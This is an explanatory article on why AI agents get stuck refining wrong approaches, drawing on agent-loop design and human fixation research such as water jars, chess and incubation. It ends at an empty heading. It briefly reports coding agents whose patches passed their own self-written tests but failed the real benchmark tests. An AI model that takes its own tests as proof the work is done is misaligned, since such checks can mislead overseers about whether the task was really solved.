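# How feedback loops lock AI agents into wrong approaches

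## What lock-in is and how agents revise their work

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents fix software bugs, search the literature and handle customers' requests. They seldom finish a task in one step, so much of their work is revising what they did earlier. Revision can repair an early mistake, but an agent can also keep refining an idea that was wrong from the beginning. Lock-in occurs when an agent stays with a wrong approach despite available evidence against it and becomes less likely to change as revision continues.

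### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which turns text into more text, and a harness, an ordinary program that runs tools for the model and controls what the model reads. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness puts together the context, meaning all the text the model reads before a step. At the start this holds general instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request.
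2. The model reads the context and produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the request and its output to the end of the context, along with the model's reasoning from that step, and goes back to step 2.

One user request can set off hundreds of these cycles. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents in much the same way and warns that errors can compound.

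Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compresses the cycle into a line:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the action, oₜ is the result that comes back, and ⊕ means "append". The formula has no term for deletion. Bolin explains that Codex deliberately begins each new context with an exact copy of the old one, so that OpenAI's servers can reuse the computation they have already done on it. If a setting changes midway, Codex usually adds a message at the end and leaves the earlier message alone. It replaces the history with a shorter version only when the history grows too long for the model to process at once.

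The model's weights do not change during a run, so information carries over from one round to the next only through the context or through files the agent has altered. A wrong guess from round one is normally still in the context at round twenty, along with everything the agent did because of it. The failures are there too, because almost every agent framework since the ReAct pattern of 2022 has deliberately kept both the action and the result word for word. Gumaan explains that they do this because an error message is useful information, and a model that reads it should not try the same thing again.

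### Self-refinement and external feedback

Self-refinement is a loop in which a model produces an answer or plan, criticises it and revises it. Most such loops come from two procedures published in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds. It kept every earlier draft and criticism in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent revises between whole attempts. After a failure, it writes a short lesson about what went wrong, the harness resets the environment, and the next attempt starts with the last few lessons in the context.

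Researchers then tied the criticism to tools such as code interpreters, and later used reinforcement learning to train self-correction into the model's weights. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces this development.

These loops differ most in where the criticism comes from. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes revision that draws only on the model's own knowledge and reasoning from revision that uses outside help, such as search results, the output of running code, people or other models. The paper points out that an improvement made with outside help does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. Whether it can is disputed, and the answer seems to depend on the task. A failing test is external feedback because its result does not depend on what the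 model thinks of its fix. In self-review, the model judges an idea it already found plausible enough to write down, usually with its own argument for the idea in the context.

People who build agents now put much of their effort into checking the agents' work. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes the outer loops that programmers write around a harness, which start the agent, test its work and decide when it may stop. Macedo ranks deterministic checks, such as a program's exit code, highest, followed by fixed rules, slow results from real use, another model's opinion, and a human's approval. He prefers deterministic checks because "A loop with nothing to push back is an agent agreeing with itself." Of fifty published loops that he classified by hand, half relied mainly on deterministic checks and another fifth on rules, while 22% relied on a model as judge.

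Agents also write tests, which makes the border less clear than it looks on the ladder. Running such a test gives a real external result, but the agent chose what to test. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, closely examines 12 bugs that had short fixes but that no agent had solved. The agents' patches compiled and passed the agents' own tests, but failed the benchmark's tests, which checked the behaviour at its source.

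### A bug and a cache

Suppose a clinic's website shows some appointments on the wrong day, and a coding agent is asked to fix it. The real cause is a time-zone error. The server stores times in universal time, and the page prints the date without converting it to local time, so a 9 p.m. appointment in New York appears under the next day.

The agent opens the code for the calendar page, sees that the page keeps a cache (a store of recent results, to save looking them up again), and concludes that the cache is serving old dates. It shortens how long entries stay in the cache. The test still fails, with a result of 15 March instead of 14 March. The agent reasons that entries from before the change must still be there, and adds code that empties the cache after every booking. The test fails with the same two dates. Next the agent gives each cache entry a version number, and then it switches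 the cache off for that page. When the test fails again, the agent decides that the browser must have its own cache.

Every step is sensible if the cache is at fault, and each fix differs from the one before. But the evidence against that theory has been in the context since the first failure. The dates are wrong by exactly one day, and only for evening appointments, whereas a stale cache would produce all sorts of wrong dates. When the errors continued with the cache switched off, the agent should have dropped the theory, but it extended it to a second cache.

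### Three conditions

An agent is locked in if its approach is wrong, evidence against the approach is available, and the agent becomes less likely to abandon the approach as rounds pass.

"Available" evidence should include both what is already in the context, like the two dates, and what the agent could get with one ordinary action, like the time-zone setting in a file it has not opened. Evidence also varies in how detailed it is. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested models with three kinds of feedback: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, the model's own analysis made with access to the correct answer, and a critique by a stronger model with the same information. The models struggled to make full use of the feedback, so evidence may not change an agent's next step even when it is in the context.

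*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) isolates this pattern in a very simple experiment. In each of 50 rounds, an agent gave a job to one of two other agents, A or B, and A was the better one. A standard algorithm for this kind of choice mostly picked A but still tried B now and then. The language-model agents settled on one of the two within the first few rounds and kept it to the end. In many of the 30 runs, they settled on B, although nothing prevented them from using one round to try A again.

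Persistence alone does not show that an agent is locked in, because a right approach can also fail several times before it works. If the bug had been in the cache, the fourth cache fix might have worked, and an agent that dropped every idea at the first failed test would finish very little. On one of the 12 unsolved bugs in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, the agent had a correct fix but abandoned it midway. The nearest published term to lock-in is "premature commitment", which *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses only for early settling that "forecloses useful revision". Mehta and Datta ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar the model's internal states were across runs at the fourth step. The agent tended to behave more consistently on questions where these states were more similar. But the questions it nearly always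 got right overlapped on this measure with those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, so the measure could not be used to distinguish well-founded confidence from a settled mistake.

Inability is different from lock-in. If the clinic's agent knows nothing about time zones, it will fail, and it may well spend an hour changing the cache, but its history isn't the cause. A fresh agent with no record of the earlier attempt can serve as a test. If it fails just as often, the record was not the obstacle. On 23 of the 100 questions in Mehta and Datta's experiment, all ten runs were wrong. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, none of 19 agents fixed a bug in the plotting library matplotlib that doubled a figure's resolution when a user saved and reloaded it. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure, but the attempt the study examines changed four files in the code that displays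 it.

If every fresh agent starts with the same wrong idea and gets stuck on it, though, comparing against a fresh agent will make a shared habit look like inability. A fresh agent's failure is therefore much less informative than its success. People have such habits too, and psychologists use the term Einstellung effect for cases where a familiar method blocks a better one.

Finally, verbatim repetition means taking exactly the same action again, which is easy to detect. Shinn and colleagues used a rule that intervened when an agent had taken the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles. But an agent can be locked in even when its log shows varied actions. In the cache example, the rule would never fire because each edit is new and only the diagnosis stays the same.

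### Five rounds

The third condition matters more than it may seem to. Suppose many agents start with the wrong approach, and each has a 30% chance of leaving it each round. After five rounds, about 17% still hold it (0.7⁵). If the chance instead starts at 30% and halves each round, about 52% still hold it after five rounds (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × 0.981).

The gap widens with more rounds. After ten rounds, 3% of the agents with a constant chance of leaving the wrong approach are still on it, compared with 51% of those with a halving chance. About half the agents with the halving chance would never leave, however long they ran. Allowing more attempts therefore works well when the chance stays constant but barely helps when it halves.

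Reading real data this way can mislead, because the average chance of leaving can fall even when no agent's chance changes. Suppose half the tasks are easy to get right, with a 60% chance of leaving in every round, and the other half are hopeless, with no chance. The average in the first round is again 30%. As the easy tasks drop out, the hopeless ones make up more of what remains, and the average falls to 17% and then 8%, much as if it were halving each round.

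| Share still wrong after round | Constant 30% | Halving from 30% | Half easy, half hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 34% | 55% | 53% |
| 4 | 24% | 53% | 51% |
| 5 | 17% | 52% | 51% |

The last two columns are almost the same, but only the halving case is lock-in, so a falling success rate is weak evidence of lock-in by itself. A clean restart distinguishes the two cases. This is a new attempt from the original state of the task, with no record of the earlier attempt. It returns a locked-in agent's success rate to 30% but doesn't raise the rate on a hopeless task.

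In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave 18 models, mostly small or now old, the short programming problems in HumanEval, with a first attempt and five rounds of debugging for each. They fitted the curve E(t) = E₀e^(−λt) to the effectiveness of each attempt. A larger λ means a faster decline, and a λ of 0.69 means effectiveness halves every round. Nine of the 17 models with a fitted curve declined faster than that. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had no curve because it solved every problem within about two attempts. The curve tracks solved problems, which is not quite the same as tracking abandoned approaches, and the decline could come entirely from the easy problems being solved first, leaving the harder ones for later rounds.

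When Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through and kept the total at six attempts, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84% to 92% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. Gains were small for models already above 90%, and an early restart lowered the scores of two of the nine models by less than a point. The problems and the number of attempts stayed the same and only the conversation history the model saw changed, so some of the decline came from that history, at least for the weaker models.

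The question is therefore which parts of the loop raise or lower the chance that an agent leaves a wrong approach in the next round. *DeepRewind* (2026), a system for repairing such commitments in research agents, is built around three ways a commitment can do harm: it narrows the hypotheses under consideration, suppresses conflicting information and makes recovery harder. In the clinic's case, a failed test should make the agent more likely to change approach. But each round also adds another paragraph about caches to the context and another layer of cache code to the files, and the agent reads all of it before deciding what the failed test means.

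## What causes fixation in people

Psychologists studied this kind of failure in people long before language models existed. They call it fixation when someone trying to solve a problem gets stuck on an unhelpful idea or method. One form of fixation is the Einstellung effect. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments on it in 1942, building on unpublished work that Zener and Duncker had done in Berlin in the late 1920s.

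### Luchins's water jars

In the task, a participant has three jars of known size, A, B and C, and unlimited water, and must measure out an exact amount by filling jars and pouring from one into another. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives a typical problem in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units, or B − A − 2C.

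Luchins began with five such problems (six by some counts), all with this solution. He then switched to a different kind of problem without announcing the change. Shulman (1951) gives the order in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*: two "critical" problems that both the long method and a much shorter one could solve, an "extinction" problem that only the short method could solve, and two more critical problems.

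| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of Luchins's participants missed the short method on the critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64% of the trained participants failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the training and started with the critical problems. Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages, and students did no better than the rest. Shulman reports that college freshmen used the long method for 77% of their answers to the first two critical problems.

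The critical problems are weaker evidence of faulty thinking than they seem, because the long method gives the right answer there and a trained person can apply it in a few seconds. Shulman objected that looking for a shortcut would probably take longer than the shortcut saved. More recently, *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* generalises this point, proposing that people are rigid because they avoid two kinds of mental effort, representing a task in detail and switching between representations. On this view, staying with B − A − 2C is a sensible way to save effort.

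The failures on the extinction problem are much harder to defend that way. The long method gives 42 where the target is 25, and a single subtraction gives the right answer, yet many participants declared the problem impossible. This is the part of the experiment that resembles lock-in, because the person can see that the approach is wrong.

More practice seems to strengthen the effect. Luchins reported, anecdotally, that extra training problems made no difference, but Crooks and McNeil varied the number from 0 to 40 and found that flexibility fell linearly as the number rose. However, their participants were repeating a method that worked, so the experiment did not test the effect of repeated failure. Shulman reviews some experiments from 1950 that come closer to testing it. In one, Richard Christie frustrated people with an unsolvable task, and the more frustrated ones tried the long method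 more often on the extinction problem. Luchins found that time pressure made people keep using the long method, even though the short one would have saved them time.

Shulman also ran a version with rats, which suggests that knowing the better way in advance does not always prevent the effect. Ten rats first learned a short, direct path to food. Shulman then used a harness to force each rat along a zigzag path about fifty times. When he removed the harness, the rats often kept taking the zigzag path, although the short one was open.

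Luchins also tried warning participants, "Don't be blind", and more than half then found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The short method was A + C, as when the jars hold 15, 39 and 3 and the target is 18. The warning gave no hint about the jars, so the large improvement suggests that many participants could have found the short method all along but had stopped looking. Many others still missed it. In 1950, Luchins and his wife Edith reviewed their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect and called them on the whole "quite ineffective", in a passage that Psychology Software Tools reproduces. They had even replaced the numbers on paper with real jars and liquid, with little success.

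### Two ways to checkmate

Luchins's participants had used the long method for only a few minutes. Bilalić and colleagues tested whether fixation also affects experts by studying chess players, whose skill is measured by official ratings. The rating scale has a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points.

Researchers showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest. One was the "smothered mate", which every young player learns. White gives up the queen to lure a black piece onto the square that the black king needs for its escape, and a knight then delivers mate. This took five moves, while the other, less familiar solution took three. In a control position, one black bishop stood on a different square, so the smothered mate no longer worked but the three-move mate still did.

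Players who missed the short mate in the first position then saw the control position. A second group of 24 weaker players saw only the control position.

| Level | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move mate when both were possible | Found it when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
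| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

The right-hand column shows that all the strong players could find the three-move mate. Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect by comparing strong players who had both solutions available with weaker players who had only the short one. International Masters (50%) did about as well as Class A players (63%), Masters (18%) about as well as Class B, and Candidate Masters as badly as Class C. In each comparison, the stronger group was rated three standard deviations, or 600 points, higher, a gap at which the stronger player almost never loses a game to the weaker one.

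These groups had only 6 to 11 members each, and comparing 0% with 0% can't give a very precise estimate. A second experiment supports the estimate better. In it, 36 other strong players looked for the best move in four more ordinary positions. The top group succeeded 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. The weaker players, working without the distracting move, succeeded 91%, 66% and 47% of the time.

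In the first experiment, every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed spent a median of 8 or 9 seconds on this extra search, and those who succeeded spent 7 to 10, so lack of effort doesn't explain the failures. The failures were also more common than strong players expected. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short one, but only 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters did.

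The familiar smothered mate slowed players down even when it was no longer possible. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), a later review by the same team, reports that players who had failed on the first position took 78 seconds on average to solve the control position, where the smothered mate was unavailable. Equally strong players who had never seen the first position took 37 seconds.

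### How attention holds a first idea

The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, and they evidently believed it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) checked this in *Why good thoughts block better ones* by recording the eye movements of Candidate Masters. None of the players who had both mates available found the shorter one. While they believed they were looking for alternatives, they looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. Players with the control position divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the key squares shortly before they announced the solution.

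The experiment was small, and Bilalić and McLeod mention five players in the group that had both mates. When the researchers told them afterwards that the short mate had been there all along, one replied, "No, it is impossible." He thought it must have been a different problem.

From these results, Bilalić and colleagues derive an account of fixation as a loop:

1. Something familiar in the problem brings a known method to mind, along with knowledge of what matters for that method.
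2. This knowledge directs attention to the parts of the problem that the method uses, and away from the rest.
3. The person therefore picks up mostly information that fits the method. Whatever doesn't fit goes unnoticed, or the person notices it and discards it.
4. The information collected in this way supports the method, so the person grows more confident in it and goes on looking in the same places.

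The loop can run even when the person is honest and careful. Everything they notice may be true, and the error comes from what they never looked at. That would explain why the players felt open-minded.

The chess recordings support the second step best. They provide much weaker support for the last two, because the smothered mate does work in that position, so the players had no evidence against it to overlook or explain away. The players searched too narrowly, which is a different failing from misjudging contrary evidence. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same loop underlies confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes) and doctors' missed diagnoses, but they present this as a proposal for others to test.

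They also suggested recording eye movements during Luchins's own task, and researchers have since done similar work. In *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, sixty students at Nagoya University measured out amounts with five imaginary jars, and the study compared the attention of those who found a shortcut with that of those who didn't. To get 14 units from jars of 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41, for example, the trained method was 79 − 24 − 41, and the shortcut was 79 − 65. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarizes research on the jar task that fits the loop. People who never switched kept their attention on the elements of the old solution, and people who thought aloud while looking for an alternative kept starting from the wrong element.

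Where people look is still an imperfect guide to what they are thinking. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, point out that a player may look back at the familiar area to work out how a better move elsewhere would affect the pieces there. In their data, players who had found the best move made many short visits to that area, while stuck players made fewer visits. The total time a player spends looking at the area can't show whether they are stuck.

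In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) showed sixty students three letters in the middle of a screen and three more around them. The students had to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the others. For TOUCH, the middle letters might spell HUT or be a jumble such as UTH. Students took an average of 15.3 seconds to find the solution when the middle letters spelled a word, and 13.4 seconds when they were a jumble. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

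Students' visits to the familiar word were shorter than their visits to a jumble, probably because a word is easier to remember. The chess account would predict that they dwell on the word. They spent longer on each of the surrounding letters, apparently because it is hard to fit a new letter into something that already reads as a whole. Familiarity helped with one part of the task and hindered another, for a net delay of two seconds. Attention sticking to the familiar item is therefore probably not the only way prior knowledge can interfere.

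### When the familiar method fails

In the chess positions described so far, the familiar solution was good but not the best. Sheridan and Reingold also tested positions where it was bad. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating) up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of twelve positions. Eight positions served to disguise the purpose of the experiment. The other four each contained a move that looked like the start of a well-known checkmate, but a black defender made the mate impossible.

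In one of the four positions, the familiar move still improved White's position, and 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it over a better move elsewhere. These 16 players kept looking at that corner of the board until they answered. Interviews afterwards showed that six of them had not ruled out checkmate when they chose the move. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away.

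Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunders gave players feedback. A player who saw that the familiar move would lose a piece had a reason to look for another move, but a player who saw that it brought some advantage did not. The feedback came entirely from the players' own calculation, since nobody told them the move was bad. Only one of the four positions had a good familiar move, so the contrast may be partly due to that position.

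In Luchins's extinction problem, the familiar method also failed visibly, yet 64% of the trained people still did not solve it. This seems to conflict with Sheridan and Reingold's result because the two experiments measured different things. Sheridan and Reingold counted players who avoided a bad move by playing any reasonable alternative, while Luchins counted people who found the one method that worked. The people who failed may well have realised that B − A − 2C was useless, and those who called the problem impossible presumably had, but they had not thought of another method. So a clear failure can make someone give up a method without making a better one easier to think of.

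People sometimes keep trying a method that has already failed several times. In their review, Bilalić and colleagues cite research in which people did this on insight problems, puzzles whose solution depends on seeing the elements in a new way.

The attention account also implies a different kind of limit. If a familiar feature sets off the loop, a problem without that feature should not cause fixation. Huang, Tang and Hu (2018) tested this with Chinese characters in *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*. Participants had to remove part of a character to leave another real character. The easy way is to remove a radical, a component with its own meaning or sound. Removing a single stroke, which means nothing by itself, is much less natural. Similarly, splitting the numeral VI into V and I is more natural than splitting X into two slanting lines.

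Participants practised the easy way either once or five to eight times before a test character. In the first experiment, with 32 people, both the easy way and the stroke solution worked on the test character, and longer practice made people slower and less likely to find the stroke solution. In the second, with 28 people, the test characters had no removable radical, so they looked different from the practice ones and only the stroke solution worked. People with more practice were again slower, but they solved as many characters as those with less practice.

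Huang and colleagues conclude that a recently practised habit persists whether or not the new problem resembles the old ones. This holds for speed, since the habit slowed people down even on unfamiliar-looking characters. But it kept people from finding the solution only when the characters were similar, so resemblance does seem to matter for the more serious effect.

### Whether expertise helps

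Psychologists have often argued that experts become rigid because so much of what they do is automatic. Bilalić and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this, found little, and weren't convinced by it. Bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules of the game. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that misleadingly suggested baseball answers. Waitresses and bartenders misjudged the water level in a tilted glass more than other people did, though a better-controlled replication found the opposite. In every case the experts were working outside their field, even the bridge players, because the new rules made bridge a different game.

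Stronger chess players were less prone to fixation. In the position with the smothered mate, the success rate fell from 100% for Grandmasters to zero for Candidate Masters. The second experiment shows two reasons. First, stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately, which left no chance for fixation. Across the experiment's four positions, the strongest players did so half the time, compared with 9% for Candidate Masters. Second, stronger players who missed the best move at first were more likely to find it later. In the positions where some players saw it at once, the top group recovered from missing it in 11 of 12 cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

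Bilalić and colleagues think the stronger players' advantage is mostly knowledge rather than flexibility. Everyone searched for about the same few seconds, but Grandmasters, unlike Candidate Masters, have met the rarer pattern often enough to recall it in that time.

If that is right, the protection should fail when the better solution is rare enough, and a third experiment found that it does. Twelve specialists in one chess opening first saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a small difference makes the same plan bad. All of them answered both correctly. The third position kept that small difference, but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan but dismissed it because rejecting it had been right a few minutes earlier. So fixation can also lead people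 to reject a good idea because it failed in a similar case.

In another position from the second experiment, the best move was fairly easy to see. All the strong players found it, and only weaker players chose the familiar one. This effect of difficulty may help explain why experts and novices did equally badly in Sheridan and Reingold's position with the good familiar move, since a single position tests only one level of difficulty and their experts' ratings ranged from 1876 to 2580. Expertise seems to protect people from fixation when the better solution is well within what they know, but it doesn't make them generally open-minded. Doctors or scientists may be no safer than anyone else when a case is unusual for them.

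### Functional fixedness and escalation of commitment

Two other effects look much like the Einstellung effect. Functional fixedness is difficulty in seeing that an object could serve an unusual purpose. The standard example is Duncker's candle problem, which *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* describes. Participants get a candle, a matchbox and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to the wall. The solution is to empty a box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this very hard because they see the box as a container, not a shelf. According to Ellis and Reingold, functional fixedness occurs when an object's usual use blocks another use, whereas the Einstellung effect occurs when experience with similar problems brings up a method that blocks another method. The candle problem doesn't require a series of practice problems because everyone already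 has a lifetime's experience of boxes.

Escalation of commitment is less closely related to fixation. The term goes back to Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which business students played an executive who had to invest a company's research money in one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had done and divided a second sum between the two. After bad results, students who had chosen the division themselves gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice from someone else. Staw attributed this to self-justification, with students putting in more money to defend their original decision. These students knew about the other division and the bad results, whereas Luchins's participants were stuck because A − C didn't occur to them.

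The right remedy depends on the cause of the fixation. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon on the clinic's cache. If the cache caused the last three date errors she fixed, and she hasn't thought of time zones, this is the Einstellung effect, and a colleague could help her by mentioning time zones. A colleague who had fixed the same three errors might get stuck too. But if she has already thought of time zones and keeps working on the cache because she told the manager it was to blame, the hint won't help. Someone who hadn't told the manager that could take over the bug and drop the cache theory at once.

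## What breaks fixation in people

When no colleague can take over the bug or offer a hint, a stuck programmer can leave the problem for a while, look at it in another form or another place, or make herself think of other explanations before going on. Psychologists have tested all three, but they have run far more experiments on the first, which they call incubation.

### Testing whether a break helps

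The famous stories about incubation are not very reliable. Gilhooly (2016) points out in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* that the mathematician Henri Poincaré described a solution coming to him as he stepped onto an omnibus nearly thirty years after it happened. Other well-known stories, such as Kekulé's dream of the benzene ring, have turned out to be false.

In the standard incubation experiment, one group works on a problem for a set time, does something else, then returns to the problem. A control group works without a break for the same total working time. The first incubation experiment, by Patrick in 1938, lacked this control. Patrick asked people to propose ways of studying heredity and environment. One group answered straight away, while the other took a diary home for two or three weeks and produced better proposals. But Dodds, Ward and Smith, in *A Review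 of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, note that nobody had told the second group to stop working on the problem during those weeks.

Silveira ran a better-controlled test in 1971 with what is now known as the cheap necklace problem. The task is to join four chains of three links each into one closed necklace. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and the budget is 15. People tend to join the chains end to end. The first join costs only 5 cents and makes half the necklace, but the full circle needs four joins and costs 20. The solution is to open all three links of one chain, for 6 cents, and use them to connect the other chains, for another 9.

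A break seems to help mainly when people have had time to get stuck. In Silveira's first experiment, 61% of the people who took a break solved the problem, compared with 47% of those who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. But people interrupted after 13 minutes did better than people interrupted after 3, so in the second experiment everyone in the break group worked for 13 minutes, left for three and a half hours and came back for another 22 minutes. In that group, 81% solved the problem, compared with 38% of those who worked for 35 minutes without stopping.

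In 1989, Kaplan tested the effect of a break using Luchins's water jar problems. Participants solved five practice problems with one formula, then four problems that also had a simpler solution. Those who did an unrelated word test in between were less likely to keep using the old formula. The break came before they had failed at anything, so the result shows a habit weakening, which is not quite the same as recovering from a dead end.

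In a 1979 chess experiment by Olton, taking a break did not make players more likely to solve a hard position. One group worked continuously and the other took a two-hour break at a time of their choosing, and half of each group solved it.

### How large the effect is

Dodds and colleagues counted 39 experiments, of which 26 found an incubation effect, 10 didn't, and 3 found one only for some participants. The most cited estimate comes from *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009), which combined 117 studies. On average, people who took a break scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who didn't (d = 0.29). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who took a break will do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time.

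That average covers different kinds of tasks. The effect was larger for divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, than for puzzles with a single hidden solution. Someone listing uses for a brick has no wrong approach to abandon, so the average doesn't directly measure how well breaks help people give one up.

Sio and Ormerod also found that the effect was larger when people worked longer before the break. An easy task during the break helped more than a demanding one and, on some problems, more than doing nothing. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis of 52 studies, found a somewhat larger average effect of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). Unlike in Sio and Ormerod's analysis, the difficulty of the break task made no clear difference.

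The advice to do something easy became popular after a 2012 experiment by Baird and colleagues, which Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014) describe in detail in *Creativity*. Participants listed unusual uses for objects in two rounds. Between rounds, one group did a demanding memory task, one did a very easy task, one rested and one had no break. Only the group with the easy task improved substantially, and only on objects they had already seen. Baird and colleagues suggested that the easy task let people's minds wander in a useful way.

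Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce this. Teng and Lien (2022), in *Propensity or diversity?*, review several, including one in which Murray and colleagues used a larger sample and found no difference between the easy and the demanding task, and another in which Steindorf and colleagues found no advantage for an easy task over continuous work. In Teng and Lien's own experiment, the 29 people who did the easy task did no better than the 31 who had no break, although the 30 who practised focused breathing produced more varied ideas than the no-break group. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, tested 85 people and found that how much their minds wandered had no significant effect on their lists of uses.

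Two-thirds of the experiments in the older review succeeded, which also seems too many for an effect of this size. An experiment comparing two separate groups needs nearly 190 people in each to detect a difference of 0.29 four times out of five. With 30 in each, about as many as Teng and Lien had, it would detect the difference only about one time in five. Some of the older experiments used designs that need fewer people, and some tasks may produce much larger effects, as the one in Silveira's second experiment seemed to. But researchers may also have left failed experiments unpublished, and in that case the true average is below 0.29.

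### Why a break might help

There are four main explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens during the break | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The wrong idea fades, so other ideas come to mind more easily | Breaks help most after a misleading start |
| Unconscious work | The mind goes on searching without the person noticing | Breaks help even before a wrong idea has formed, and a similar task gets in the way |
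| Rest | Tired attention recovers | Resting helps more than doing another task |
| New cues | Something in the surroundings suggests the answer | Breaks help only when a useful cue turns up |

Secretly working on the problem during a break probably doesn't explain why breaks help. People who did so should do worse at the task meant to occupy them. Gilhooly and his colleagues found that people did mental rotations and anagrams just as well during a break as other people did outside one.

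The evidence for rest is mixed. An easy task helps more than doing nothing, but *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* reports that resting has relatively often helped more than another activity. That review treats recovery from tiredness and incubation as separate effects with different causes, so a rested person can still be pursuing the wrong idea.

New cues during a break can affect whether people solve a problem. Suppose the task is to find one word that goes with "ship", "outer" and "crawl". Seeing "space" during the break should help, and seeing "ocean" should get in the way. Ritter and Dijksterhuis report that such cues have had strong effects in both directions. But experimenters usually fill breaks with arithmetic or anagrams that contain no useful cues, so cues can't explain most of the experiments in which a break helped.

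The unconscious work explanation is harder to judge. Its supporters rely on "immediate incubation", in which people hear the problem and then do something else before starting on it. They have had no time to form a wrong idea, so they have none to forget. Gilhooly found that people still produced more unusual uses for objects after such a delay, and that the delay helped more than a break partway through the task. Another experiment from his group found that people did better on a verbal task after a spatial break, and on a spatial task after a verbal one, as one would expect if unconscious work needs the same mental resources as the main task. But these experiments used open-ended tasks, so they provide little evidence about how someone leaves a wrong approach.

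More direct evidence for unconscious work is thin. In *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, Macchi, Turco and colleagues (2026) measured the pupils of 82 students, since pupils widen with mental effort. During a break filled with simple sums, the pupils of those who solved the problem stayed wide, while those of the non-solvers and of a control group given no problem gradually shrank. Macchi and colleagues interpret this as unconscious effort, but consciously thinking about the problem or trying harder at everything might produce the same pattern.

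Results on sleep also conflict. In an experiment by Wagner and colleagues, almost 60% of people who slept found a hidden shortcut in a number task, compared with 23% of those who stayed awake. But *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* reports no benefit from napping when people retried a riddle. Among 84 people who had failed to solve it, 4 of 20 succeeded after resting awake, 1 of 20 after a nap without REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), and 5 of 44 after a nap with it. With only ten solvers, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

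### Planting a wrong idea

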